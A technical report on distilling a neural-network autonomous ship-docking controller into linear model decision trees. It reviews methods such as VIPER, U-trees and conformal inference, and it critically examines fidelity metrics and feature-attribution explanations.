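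A drawback of using the same boxes for every command is that the algorithm may choose a split that slightly improves all five commands over one that greatly improves a single command. The average also counts errors that don't affect the ship. When a thruster gives no force, its angle is irrelevant, but the algorithm may still add leaves to match it. One remedy would be to measure the error in the total force and turning moment on the ship, although the tree would then be a less direct copy of the network's commands.

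A shared tree is probably the better default for a ship with coupled thrusters. Separate trees make more sense when the commands are nearly independent or when an engineer wants to study one command with the smallest possible tree.

The same comparison confirmed that a hierarchy among the inputs made trees more accurate and faster to build. Gjærum's thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, concludes that domain knowledge in general has the same benefits.

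### Sampling the states that the tree visits

The later docking trees learned only from runs in which the network steered. If a tree steers instead, its small errors move the ship into states that the network would have avoided. The tree has few examples from those states, so its errors there may be larger and carry the ship further off course.

An existing method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by letting the tree steer, asking the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached, and adding the answers to the data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended it into an algorithm called VIPER, which also gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. Each round of VIPER has four steps:

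- Run the current tree (in the first round, the network itself) and record the states it reaches.
- Label each state with the network's own action and add it to all the earlier data.
- Draw a new sample from the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
- Build a new tree from that sample.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the network from then on, and V(s) is the expected total reward when the network also chooses the first action. The difference between V(s) and the lowest Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. This loss would be small in open water but large for a ship moving quickly ten metres from the quay, so the sample would contain more states like the latter. After the last round, the developer keeps the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

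Bastani and colleagues built a small example to show why the weights matter. One simple rule agrees with the best policy in all but one state but earns nothing, because the reward depends on the action only in that state. Another rule disagrees almost everywhere and still earns nearly the maximum. An algorithm that only counts agreements would wrongly choose the first rule. *ReShap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a simulated moon landing, where a decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and a simpler model in 73%. The tree earned less than half the network's return, while the simpler model earned almost twice as much as the network.

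The weighting had a large effect on tree size. For a version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes (branching points and leaves) that played perfectly, whereas DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER ran for 80 rounds and recorded 10 games in each.

In theory, the reward lost by copying a network with DAgger can grow with the square of the number of steps. Bastani and colleagues proved that, with their weighting, this loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the copy is accurate in the critical states. However, the proof assumes a kind of training that decision trees don't permit, so the evidence for VIPER's trees is experimental.

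VIPER would need some adaptation for the docking network. The Pong controller chooses between three actions, whereas the thrusters accept any value in a range. PPO also trains an estimate of V but not of Q. Bastani and colleagues suggest replacing Q with the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action, but this measures how strongly the network prefers an action and may be a poor measure of danger. In their experiment closest to docking, they copied a PPO-trained network for a simulated running robot into a tree with 9,757 nodes, which earned 4,014 points against the network's 4,189. Its size suggests that trees with constant leaves may need many nodes to produce continuous commands. VIPER can also fit trees with linear leaves, and the researchers used it to fit one with three nodes to a conventional pole-balancing controller.

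The first NTNU procedure was already similar to DAgger, since it let the tree steer and collected states from its failures. The extra simulations this takes seem necessary if the tree will replace the network. If the network keeps steering and the tree only explains its commands, only the states the network reaches matter. Examples from the tree's own mistakes would then use up leaves on situations that may never occur, and it would be better to simulate the network steering in wind and current.

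### U-trees and pruning

The linear model U-tree is an earlier design for learning from a continuous stream of data. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) uses it to copy networks that estimate Q for a short list of actions, with one tree per action. As the network plays, the algorithm sorts each batch of new examples into the leaves and adjusts the leaf formulas in small steps. It splits a leaf only when these adjustments no longer improve the leaf's formula enough.

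Unlike the NTNU trees, U-trees are built by choosing the split that makes the values within each group vary as little as possible, without first fitting formulas to the groups. This is faster but can lead to worse splits. In the five-point example, the algorithm would split at −1.5 or 1.5, because isolating one end point reduces the variance most. After fitting lines, that split leaves a mean squared error of 0.24, whereas the split at 0 leaves no error.

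The experiments again showed how much a tree's performance depends on its training data. In a task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, an older algorithm called M5 produced a model tree with less than half the U-tree's prediction error. But M5's tree took an average of 179 steps to get the car up the hill, compared with 155 for the U-tree and 126 for the network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the history used to train both trees, which included the network's poor early attempts. M5 fitted all of it equally, while the U-tree fitted the most recent examples more closely.

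Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, tested two ways of keeping U-trees small. Pre-pruning does not split a leaf whose error is already below a threshold. Post-pruning builds the full tree, passes new data through it, and removes the leaves below a node if the node's own linear model predicts that data better than they do.

Pre-pruning had little consistent effect, and Green and Sheppard advise against it. Post-pruning always reduced the number of leaves and usually kept or improved the accuracy. In the best case, for a network that balances a pole, it cut the average tree from 121 leaves to 64 and the typical error from 3.30 to 1.20. Its effect on control was unpredictable. In a task with a swinging two-part chain, it improved the score from −352 to −247 for one network and worsened it from −306 to −330 for another. They recommend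 testing the pruned and unpruned trees on new data before choosing.

The docking data is small enough to store, so there is little reason to use a U-tree. Even 800 full-length runs would give 2 million examples of 13 numbers each, or around 200 megabytes. U-trees are also designed for networks that estimate Q and choose from a short list of actions, and the docking network does neither. Post-pruning, however, would be easy to add to the NTNU algorithm, because it needs only some fresh runs and the formula that the algorithm has already fitted at each branching point.

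### Slanted splits and globally optimal trees

Two further approaches give up some of the simplicity of the NTNU trees for a closer fit. The first uses oblique trees, whose splits test a weighted sum of inputs, such as whether distance − 10 × speed is below 20. Testing distance against speed makes physical sense for a ship that has to stop in time, and an ordinary tree can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase of boxes. *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (2025) combines oblique splits with linear leaves. Gjærum and colleagues rejected oblique trees because they are harder to read and much slower to build. For a few known relationships, a developer could get part of the benefit by adding the weighted sums as inputs to an ordinary tree.

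The second approach replaces greedy search with a single optimisation problem for the whole tree, which Mitrai (2025) solved exactly in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*. The optimisation sets every threshold, assigns every example to a node and determines all the formulas, with a penalty for extra splits and large coefficients. The formulas in the leaves can combine 19 building blocks, including powers and exponentials.

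Mitrai tested this on a chemical reactor with one measured state, the concentration, and one command, the inflow. The trees copied a conventional controller that plans ahead at every step, not a neural network. With 50 examples and at most four leaves, the problem had 1,615 variables, and a commercial solver finished in 3.4 seconds. The symbolic tree's average error on test data was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for a greedily built linear model tree of the same depth. When the trees controlled the reactor, the symbolic tree's total deviation from the target was 1.9% higher than the original controller's, and the linear tree's was 89% higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear trees, which could have used more leaves, and it doesn't separate the benefit of exact optimisation from that of the richer formulas.

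The symbolic formulas can also be hard to read. In one of the four regions, the original controller held the inflow at 75 litres per minute. The optimal tree expressed this constant as 71.983 + 1.088eˣ − 0.407x²eˣ + 0.421xe^(1/x), which stays close to 75 throughout the region but makes it hard to see that the original inflow was constant.

Scale is the main obstacle for ships. The optimisation problem needs a yes-or-no variable for every pairing of an example with a node. With 800 docking runs of 800 steps each and a tree of 312 leaves, it needs about 400 million variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. Exact optimisation is therefore realistic only for a small part of the task, such as modelling forward thrust as a function of distance and speed during the last few metres. Comparing the greedy algorithm's tree with a provably optimal small tree for that part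 could also show how much accuracy the greedy algorithm loses.

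## Measuring how closely the tree follows the network

A finished tree returns a command for every state, including states it has no examples from, so the developer has to measure how close its commands are to the network's. Across two papers, Gjærum and colleagues compared the individual commands, the total force on the ship, the path the ship took and the result of the docking attempt. Command error is the easiest of these to measure but the least relevant to safety, and the docking result is the most relevant. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extract trees with slanted splits and linear leaves from neural controllers. They distinguish fidelity, which is how close the tree's commands are to the network's, from performance, which is the tree's success at the task, and a tree can have high fidelity but poor performance.

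### Error in each command

Command error is the absolute difference between the tree's and the network's outputs for the same recorded state, averaged over many states. The table shows this mean error for the docking trees as a percentage of each command's range, with the standard deviation in brackets. The range is 170 kN for the stern forces, 180 degrees for the angles and 100 kN for the bow force.

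| Command | 681 leaves | 467 leaves | 100 leaves | 312 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stern force | 9.3 (15.1) | 7.0 (11.2) | 2.7 (5.5) | 2.1 (4.6) |
| Second stern force | 8.4 (12.8) | 5.3 (10.2) | 2.4 (4.3) | 2.0 (4.2) |
| First stern angle | 9.2 (13.1) | 4.4 (8.0) | 1.9 (4.3) | 1.4 (3.9) |
| Second stern angle | 7.6 (11.5) | 7.8 (10.5) | 2.7 (4.5) | 2.0 (4.5) |
| Bow force | 9.1 (15.9) | 3.8 (6.8) | 1.8 (4.0) | 1.3 (3.5) |

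Gjærum and colleagues report an error of 3.66 degrees for the second stern angle of the 312-leaf tree. They list this as 2.15% of the range, but it is 2.03%.

The two papers used different test data. In the first, Gjærum and colleagues tested the 681-leaf tree in 1,000 runs from random starting points. They cut each run at step 800 because the tree matches the network well at the berth, and a long stay there would have lowered the average error. They mention no such cut for the later trees. If the 150 later runs lasted the full 2,500 steps and the trees had almost no error at the berth, the error during the approach would be about three times the figure in the table. For the first stern force of the 312-leaf tree, that would be over 6% instead of 2.1%. The three later trees were tested on the same data, so they can be compared with each other, but part of the drop from about 9% to 2% between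 the papers may come from the change of data.

An overall mean also gives every location the same weight. The 681-leaf tree usually made its largest errors early in a run, when the ship was far from the harbour and had room to recover. An error of the same size two metres from the quay would be much more serious. Reporting the error by distance from the quay would be more useful.

### Error in total force and turning moment

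The ship responds to the combined effect of its three thrusters. Gjærum and colleagues calculate this effect as a forward force F_x, a sideways force F_y and a turning moment T:

- F_x = Σ fᵢ cos αᵢ
- F_y = Σ fᵢ sin αᵢ
- T = Σ fᵢ (l_ix sin αᵢ − l_iy cos αᵢ)

Here fᵢ and αᵢ are the force and angle of thruster i, and l_ix and l_iy are its distances forward and sideways from the ship's centre.

Different thruster commands can have the same effect on the ship. Suppose the network sets both stern thrusters to 50 kN straight ahead, while the tree sets both to 57.7 kN, with one turned 30 degrees to port and the other 30 degrees to starboard. Each angle error is 17% of the range, far above any average in the table. But the sideways forces cancel, and if the thrusters are mounted symmetrically, both sets of commands give the ship 100 kN of forward force and no turning moment.

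Small command errors can also add up. Suppose the network again commands 50 kN straight ahead on both thrusters, and the 312-leaf tree makes errors of average size, commanding about 3.5 kN too much on each thruster and angles that are off by 2.5 and 3.7 degrees to the same side. Each error is at most about 2% of the command's range. Together, they produce a sideways force of 5.7 kN where the network produces none. If the thrusters are 30 metres behind the centre, they also produce a turning moment of about 170 kNm, and the ship starts to swing.

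Gjærum and colleagues plotted total force and moment for two runs in which the network steered. The tree's curves were very similar to the network's, except for jumps at leaf boundaries. They did not publish average errors in force or moment. Anyone with the logged commands and the thruster positions could compute these errors in minutes, and an approving authority could reasonably ask for them.

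### Difference in path

In a path comparison, the tree and the network each steer the simulated ship from the same starting point, which tests them in the closed loop.

Whether errors accumulate depends on how the ship and its controller respond to a deviation. As a rough model, suppose each step multiplies the deviation from the network's path by a factor *a*, and new command errors then add 1 millimetre, whatever the value of *a*. With *a* = 0.9, the controller corrects a tenth of the deviation at every step, and the deviation never exceeds 1 centimetre. With *a* = 1, it reaches 80 centimetres after 800 steps. With *a* = 1.01, it would reach 286 metres in the same number of steps, and the ship would collide with something well before then.

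Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this gap can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof concerns smooth copies that learn only from recorded runs, without knowledge of how the system moves. In a simulated system they designed to be difficult, switching the control off eventually gave smaller errors than any learned copy. A stable system and a small command error are therefore not enough to guarantee a similar path. The theorem doesn't show that docking trees must drift, because a linear model tree is not smooth, and the NTNU group had a simulator and could ask the network for a command in any state.

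Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple copying works if the original controller keeps the system stable and the recorded runs are spread widely enough over the states. To get such a spread in practice, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues group the states the network visits into clusters, add random noise to the cluster centres and compute the network's command at each new point. With every input scaled to run from 0 to 1, they found noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 sufficient. For a distance input spanning 400 metres, this would be 60 metres, which would put some of the sampled ships on land. A docking version would therefore need less noise near the quay.

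Gjærum and colleagues plotted paths for the later docking trees from two difficult starting points. From the first, the ship had to back up, straighten its heading and control its forward and sideways speed at the same time. According to the text, the 100-leaf and 312-leaf trees completed this run and the 467-leaf tree hit the harbour boundary. According to the caption, all three failed, and nothing else in the paper resolves the contradiction. From the second starting point, the route passed close to the boundary. The caption again lists all three trees as failing, and the text states only that the 312-leaf tree did best.

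The tree can deviate from the network's path without endangering the ship. In another run, the 312-leaf tree and the network took different routes and both reached the berth, although the network earned more reward. To judge whether a deviation matters, the developer needs to know how close it brought the ship to an obstacle.

### Difference in outcome

In the first paper, a run failed if the ship touched an obstacle, and the 681-leaf tree failed "approximately 3%" more often than the network. Gjærum and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the network failed in 10% of runs, the tree would have failed in about 13% on the first reading and about 10.3% on the second. They also published no failure rate for the 312-leaf tree, which had the lowest command errors.

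The difference between two failure rates also doesn't show how often the tree and the network had different outcomes in the same run. If the tree fails in 30 more runs out of 1,000 than the network, it may have failed in 30 runs where the network succeeded, or it may have failed in 80 such runs and succeeded in 50 where the network failed. Counting the runs where both succeeded, both failed, only the tree failed and only the network failed would distinguish these cases. Gjærum and colleagues do report that when only the tree failed, the two paths were usually very similar until the end, and they conclude that the tree's explanations were still useful in those runs.

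Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure performance as the surrogate's total reward divided by the network's, which should be close to 1. For docking, this ratio would be a poor measure of safety. If a failed run earned nothing and every other run matched the network's reward, three extra failures in 100 runs would lower the ratio only to about 0.97.

Green and Sheppard found especially clear cases in which trees with lower output error performed worse. For each of several simple control tasks, they trained two networks to the same target score, one of which tolerated more noise, and copied both into linear model U-trees. In the pole-balancing task, both networks kept the pole up for all 500 steps. A pruned tree copied from the less tolerant network had a typical error of 1.20 and kept the pole up for about 17 steps, no better than random actions. The corresponding tree from the more tolerant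 network had a larger error, 1.42, but lasted 62 steps. In the hill-climbing task, the trees with errors of 131 to 158 typically failed to get the car up the hill, while those with errors of 462 to 497 did nearly as well as their network.

These errors are measured in predicted reward, whose scale can differ between networks, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a low error didn't ensure a usable tree. Green and Sheppard suggest that the tree pushed the system into states for which the less tolerant network had no good strategy. If they are right, a developer who wants the tree to steer should first test how well the network performs under noise.

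If the tree is used only to explain the network's commands, its own docking record is indirect evidence of how closely it follows the network. The tree's error in force and moment while the network controls the vessel, particularly near the quay, is more relevant.

### Why a mean error is not an error bound

An error bound has to hold everywhere in a region, and the published standard deviations suggest that some errors are much larger than the mean. For the first stern force, the 312-leaf tree has a mean error of 3.55 kN and a standard deviation of 7.78 kN. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation would be only about 4.4 kN. The tree's output is probably very close to the network's most of the time and occasionally far off.

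Suppose a tree is wrong by 2.25 kN in 97.3% of states and by 50 kN in the other 2.7%. If the published standard deviation refers to the size of the errors, this tree matches the published mean and standard deviation. In an approach of 800 steps, it would be wrong by 50 kN about 22 times. Those errors would barely affect the ship if they were scattered over the approach, but 22 in a row beside the quay could cause a collision.

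The developer should therefore also publish the largest error found and the states where it occurred. The error may be larger at states outside the sample, so a worst-case bound has to come from analysing the network and the tree themselves.

### How much of the input space the tests cover

The trees use eight inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten bins gives 10⁸ (100 million) cells. The 800 runs used to build the later trees contain at most 800 × 2,500 = 2 million states. Even if every state fell into a different cell, they would cover only 2% of the cells. The real share must be much smaller, because successive states are often in the same cell and the ship repeats a cycle of states once it reaches the berth.

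Coverage is even lower when counting only the states used to test fidelity. The 150 test runs contain at most 375,000 states, enough to cover 0.4% of the cells. The cells are also coarse, since ten bins over 400 metres are each 40 metres wide. One bin would contain both a ship touching the quay and one safely clear of it. With twenty bins per input, there are 25.6 billion cells, and the data used to build the tree could cover less than 0.01% of them.

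These percentages are too pessimistic because most of the cells describe situations that cannot occur. In a harbour with fixed obstacles, the ship's position and heading determine the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, so only six of the eight inputs can vary independently. This cuts the possible cells from 100 million to a few million. The ship's dynamics rule out more. For example, a ship will not be moving sideways at full speed just after a slow, straight approach.

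Agreement between the tree and the network should be calculated as a share of the reachable states, which are those the ship can get into from an approved starting point with the network steering, in the approved wind and current, and with realistic sensor errors. This set is far smaller than the full grid but larger than the set of recorded states, which came from a simulator without wind.

A developer can estimate coverage of the reachable states by simulating new runs across the whole operating envelope and counting how often the ship enters a cell where earlier tests found an acceptable error. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that adapt to their context, similarly recommends reporting the share of test cases where a surrogate has an acceptable local fit, and flagging regions where a surrogate for the whole domain is unreliable. For a linear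 model tree, the leaves are natural regions to report on. The 150 test runs would provide an average of up to 1,200 states per leaf of the 312-leaf tree, but the states would be spread very unevenly, and the developer should flag any leaf with only a handful.

### Probabilistic limits from conformal inference

Conformal inference turns a set of measured errors into a limit that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the type of surrogate. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of this method.

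1. Fit the surrogate to one part of the data.
2. Compute the size of its error on each of the n examples in the other part.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable probability of exceeding the limit, α, and take the k-th smallest error as the limit d, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

If the new case and the n examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the error in the new case is at most d with probability at least 1 − α.

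The 150 NTNU test runs would be suitable for this because they played no part in building or choosing the trees. The states within a run are not independent, so each run should count as one example, represented by its largest command error. For a probability of 95%, k is 151 × 0.95 rounded up, or 144. The largest error in a new run then has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding the 144th smallest of the 150 values. For 99%, k is 150, so the limit is the largest error in the sample. For 99.5%, k would be 151, so 150 runs are too few to set a limit. A probability of 99.9% would take at least 999 test runs, which is feasible in simulation but not with a real ship.

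Such a limit would be more informative than a mean, but it may not be strong enough for safety. A ferry that docks 20 times a day could exceed a 95% limit once a day on average. The limit can also be too large to be useful. A poor tree can have a 95% limit too, but its d might be 120 kN when a good tree's is 20 kN.

The probability is also an average over all new runs. If 5% of dockings take place in a strong crosswind, the tree could exceed the limit in every one of them and the 95% figure would still be correct. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the range of conditions into smaller regions and repeating the procedure in each. For the hill-climbing car, with only its starting position and speed varying, one version of their method produced 364 regions with 100 simulations each, or at least 36,400 in total. A docking run has six starting values, plus wind and current, so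 the same approach would need many more simulations.

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different distribution than the test runs. A different harbour, stronger currents, a retrained network or letting the tree steer in place of the network would each require new runs. The runs must also reflect how often each condition occurs in service, which a developer may not know until the ship is operating.

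Fan and colleagues trained their surrogates to predict the margin by which a whole simulated run would meet a stated requirement, rather than to copy a controller. For docking, a surrogate could predict the ship's smallest distance from the quay during a run. If it predicted at least 6 metres for every start in a region and the conformal limit on its error was 4 metres, the network would keep the ship at least 2 metres clear with 95% probability. This would be direct evidence about the network in the simulated conditions, but it would not explain any of the network's commands.

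### Matching the network and being right about the task

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) argues that fidelity to a network is a poor guide to how well a surrogate does the network's task. The experiments use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

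That last gap is suspiciously large. If Eshbaugh fitted and scored all the models on the same data, the gap would imply that a simple linear correction could raise the network's own R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That seems unlikely for a trained network, so some of the gap may come from how the models were fitted or scored.

A second experiment supports the argument without depending on that figure. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in that range but better in the top 10%, because the network's own predictions had deteriorated there. The fidelity score did not reflect this reversal, since the R² between the surrogate and the network was about 0.65 in both ranges.

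Fidelity also doesn't show whether the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the network. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between outputs external fidelity and agreement between decision processes internal fidelity. In a fixed harbour, for example, a tree could use the distance to the berth while the network uses the distance to the nearest obstacle. The tree's commands could still closely match the network's because the two distances change together near the quay.

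Docking has no list of correct commands to score the tree against, so the closest substitute is whether the ship docks safely. Even a perfect copy of the NTNU network would fail wherever the network fails, so high fidelity is no evidence that the network is safe. An explanation still needs fidelity, because a tree that corrected the network's mistakes would hide them from the people looking for them.

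## Reading explanations from the tree

The NTNU trees explain the network's commands through feature attributions calculated from the formulas in the active leaf. These attributions take almost no time to compute, but they are easy to misread, and some of their faults would remain even if the tree copied the network perfectly.

### The attribution formula

In each leaf, a command is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Gjærum and colleagues define the attribution of an input f as

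I_f = w_f·x_f / Σ_j |w_j·x_j|,

where w_f is the input's weight, x_f is its current value, and the sum runs over all inputs. The sizes of the attributions add up to 100%, and the sign shows whether an input raised or lowered the command.

Suppose a leaf computes the command as f = 20x + 4d, with x = 0.1 and d = 5. The contributions are 2 and 20, so x gets 9% of the credit and d gets 91%, although the weight of x is five times larger. These shares correctly describe what makes up the command, but they can mislead someone who wants to know what would change it, because adding 1 to x would raise the command by 20, while adding 1 to d would raise it by only 4.

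Multiplying each weight by its input makes the attribution independent of units, so it doesn't matter whether the heading error is in degrees or radians. But the attribution depends on where the scale starts. The invented tree from the start of this report has a leaf with the formula thrust = 0.8 × distance − 20 × speed. At 30 metres and 2 m/s, the contributions are 24 and −40, so distance gets 37.5% and speed gets −62.5%. If the developer had measured distance from a point 100 metres behind the berth, the formula would be 0.8 × distance − 80 − 20 × speed. The ship would receive the same commands, but distance would get 72% and speed −28%.

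### What happens at the berth

The two distance inputs to the docking trees are measured from the berth, so they and their contributions approach zero as the ship arrives, whatever their weights. Suppose the command is f = 20x + 4d, where x is the distance to the berth and d stays at 5. As x falls from 1 to 0.01, its share of the command falls from 50% to 1%, although the command remains just as sensitive to x.

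The published attributions follow this pattern. In the run that Gjærum and colleagues analysed, the distances to the berth and the heading error seemed to matter most for about the first 250 steps. After the ship arrived, at around step 750, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle got the most credit for every command. The formula could produce much of this shift without any change in the network's strategy, because with the quay alongside, the direction of the nearest obstacle is about 90 degrees, while the distances to the berth are close to zero. The shift therefore may not mean that the network had switched from finding the berth to avoiding the quay.

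Gjærum and colleagues defend the attributions with a different argument. At the berth, the obstacle's distance and direction and the ship's rate of turn changed the most, while the distances to the berth hardly changed. They claim that feed-forward neural networks are one-to-one, so the inputs that changed must have caused the commands to change and are the correct explanation.

Feed-forward networks are not generally one-to-one, so different inputs can produce the same output. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs zero for a whole range of inputs. The docking network also has too few outputs to be one-to-one, because no continuous function can map eight or more independent variables to five without giving some different inputs the same output.

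A fixed network's command changes only if at least one input changes, but this weaker fact wouldn't justify the attributions either, because they divide up the size of a command, not the change in it. If d stays at 5 in the example while x moves between 0.1 and 0.2, x causes all of the change, yet d gets between 83% and 91% of the credit. To explain a change, a developer could replace each input's value in the formula with its change over the last few seconds, provided the ship is still in the same leaf.

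### What the leaf formula leaves out

The other leaf of the invented tree applies beyond 50 metres and has the formula thrust = 50 − 15 × speed. At 200 metres and 0.1 m/s, the thrust is 48.5 kN. The attribution formula assigns everything to speed, with a negative sign, although speed only reduced the thrust by 1.5 kN, because it ignores the constant 50 kN. It assigns nothing to distance, even though the ship is in this leaf only because it is more than 50 metres away. If a leaf contained only a constant, the attribution would be zero divided by zero, so there would be no explanation.

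Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise caution about adding the tests on the path to the explanation, because even a tree that cannot be simplified further may contain irrelevant splits. The thresholds are also part of the tree, so "because the distance is over 50 metres" explains why the tree used a formula, but the network may have no rule that changes at 50 metres.

Attributions also jump at leaf boundaries. In the invented tree, at 2 m/s, distance's share of the attribution jumps from zero to 50% as the ship crosses the 50-metre line. The network's commands have no such jumps because its output is continuous. In the analysed docking run, the attributions changed quickly and were least clear between about steps 250 and 750, two thirds of the approach. Averaging them over several seconds would make them easier to follow but delay them.

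The explanations are also hard to interpret because each covers a single command, while the thrusters act on the ship together. The tree even attributes the angle of an idle thruster to the inputs. Different settings can have the same total effect, so it is hard to tell from any one command what manoeuvre the network is performing. A developer could instead fit the leaf formulas to the total forward force, sideways force and turning moment. Those explanations would be closer to how a seafarer thinks about a manoeuvre, although they wouldn't show why the network uses a particular thruster.

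### Similar commands for different reasons

An attribution depends on the slopes of the tree's formulas, which can be wrong even where its commands are nearly right. If the tree and the network differ by at most ε across a leaf of width h, their average slopes across the leaf can still differ by as much as 2ε/h. With an ε of 3.5 kN, roughly the 312-leaf tree's average error for the first stern force, the slope in a leaf 10 metres wide could be off by 0.7 kN per metre, nearly as much as the invented tree's distance weight of 0.8. In a leaf 100 metres wide, the limit would be 0.07 kN per metre. Adding small leaves near the berth may therefore improve the commands while making the explanations less reliable.

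The explanation can also credit the wrong input when two inputs change together, as the distances to the berth and the nearest obstacle can do close to the quay. If the obstacle is always 2 metres closer than the berth throughout a leaf, the formulas 4 × berth distance and 4 × obstacle distance + 8 give identical commands, but the first credits only the berth distance and the second only the obstacle distance. Data from that leaf cannot show which distance the network uses.

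In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far models that give similar answers also agree on what the answers depend on. They gave eleven language models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's preference for yes over no shifted. The median r² between two models, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the original answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Every pair of models agreed less on the effects of the deletions than on the answers.

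Part of this gap arises because it is easy to agree on a correct answer. The gap narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. Unlike a docking tree, which is trained to copy a controller, these models were not trained to copy one another, so the figures don't predict how large the gap would be on a ship.

However, a developer could easily adapt the method by taking 1,000 recorded states, changing one input at a time by a small, physically possible amount, and comparing how the tree's and the network's commands change. With eight inputs, this takes 8,000 comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds. If two inputs can only change together, the developer would have to treat them as one. The comparisons would directly measure whether the tree's explanations apply to the network.

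### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* compared the suitability of LMTs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. LIME creates variations of the current state, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the resulting commands, giving the closest variations the most weight. SHAP replaces different combinations of inputs with values from reference data and averages how much restoring each input's true value changes the command. Both methods query the network itself, so their explanations don't depend on a tree's fidelity.

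Unlike the NTNU formula, SHAP measures each input's contribution relative to that input's average in the reference data. For a linear formula with independent inputs, the contribution is w_f × (x_f − average of x_f). If the average distance is 150 metres and the weight is 0.8, distance contributes −120 kN when the ship is at the berth. The NTNU formula gives zero for the same state. The two methods can therefore give very different contributions for the same leaf, even when both are calculated correctly. SHAP values also change with the reference data. Adding many states recorded at the berth would lower the average distance and bring the −120 kN closer to zero.

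The tree is faster to explain from. Gjærum and colleagues cite the docking comparison as evidence that methods that build a new local model for each explanation are often too slow for real-time use. The 312-leaf tree needs at most 12 tests and 40 multiplications to explain all five commands. Exact SHAP has to try 256 combinations of the eight inputs. With 100 reference states, this means running the network 25,600 times, or about 4 billion multiplications. A modern graphics card should do that in a fraction of a second, so for a network this small, speed is probably a weaker argument for trees than it was in 2021.

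There is less evidence on whether the methods agree. Carbone found that the attributions from linear model trees "appear comparable" to SHAP's, but for a path-following network rather than a docking one. A later NTNU master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), applied LIME and SHAP to docking controllers with the same numbers of inputs and commands as Rørvik's. It obtained attributions for every command but left open how to use them in practice.

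LIME and SHAP change inputs separately, so in a harbour they can create impossible states, such as a ship beside the berth with the nearest obstacle 200 metres away. The network never trained on such states, so its commands there reveal little about how it steers. Gjærum and colleagues also cite earlier research in which both methods failed to expose a model's bias because the model behaved differently on artificial inputs. The later docking trees avoid this problem because they learn from states recorded in actual runs.

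A developer who has the network's weights can explain a single command without a surrogate, by using backpropagation to calculate the network's exact slopes at the current state. A related method, integrated gradients, combines the slopes along a straight line from a reference state to the current one. The tree is more useful for seeing how the command varies across a region, since each of its formulas covers an entire leaf.

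### A decision tree for survey vehicles

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, tried a simpler kind of explanation on control software for underwater and surface vehicles. The software followed fixed rules and was not a neural network. Their surrogate was a plain decision tree with at most 15 leaves. It predicted which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out, such as surveying, moving to a new location or avoiding an obstacle. Its five inputs included the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. A second program turned the prediction and its main causes into an English sentence.

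The tree learned from 5,056 examples recorded in ten simulated missions and predicted the behaviour correctly about 90% of the time. A small neural network trained for the same purpose did no better. In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the tree's accuracy rose to 99%. However, the trial left out the hold-position behaviour, which the tree had sometimes misclassified in simulation, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the tree works better on real vehicles.

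One of the four explanations that Gavriilidis and colleagues present in detail was false. The vehicle had already started its survey, but the tree relied on a progress signal that didn't reflect this, so it predicted the wrong behaviour. A simple safeguard would be to compare the prediction with the behaviour the software has selected and show no explanation if they differ. A docking system could similarly hide the attributions whenever the tree's command differs too much from the network's.

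The researchers also calculated SHAP values for the tree's predictions. In the false explanation, the tree used three inputs, but SHAP attributed the prediction only to the current objective. In another case, the tree identified a survey from the progress signal alone, but SHAP also attributed the prediction to two other inputs. Both explanations describe the same small tree, so poor fidelity can't account for the difference.

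An operator would probably find a sentence describing the vessel's behaviour more useful than a set of percentages. For example, "reversing to straighten the heading" would explain a docking manoeuvre better than 40 separate attributions. Producing such descriptions would require a reliable way to divide the network's continuous commands into named manoeuvres.

### Displays for developers and operators

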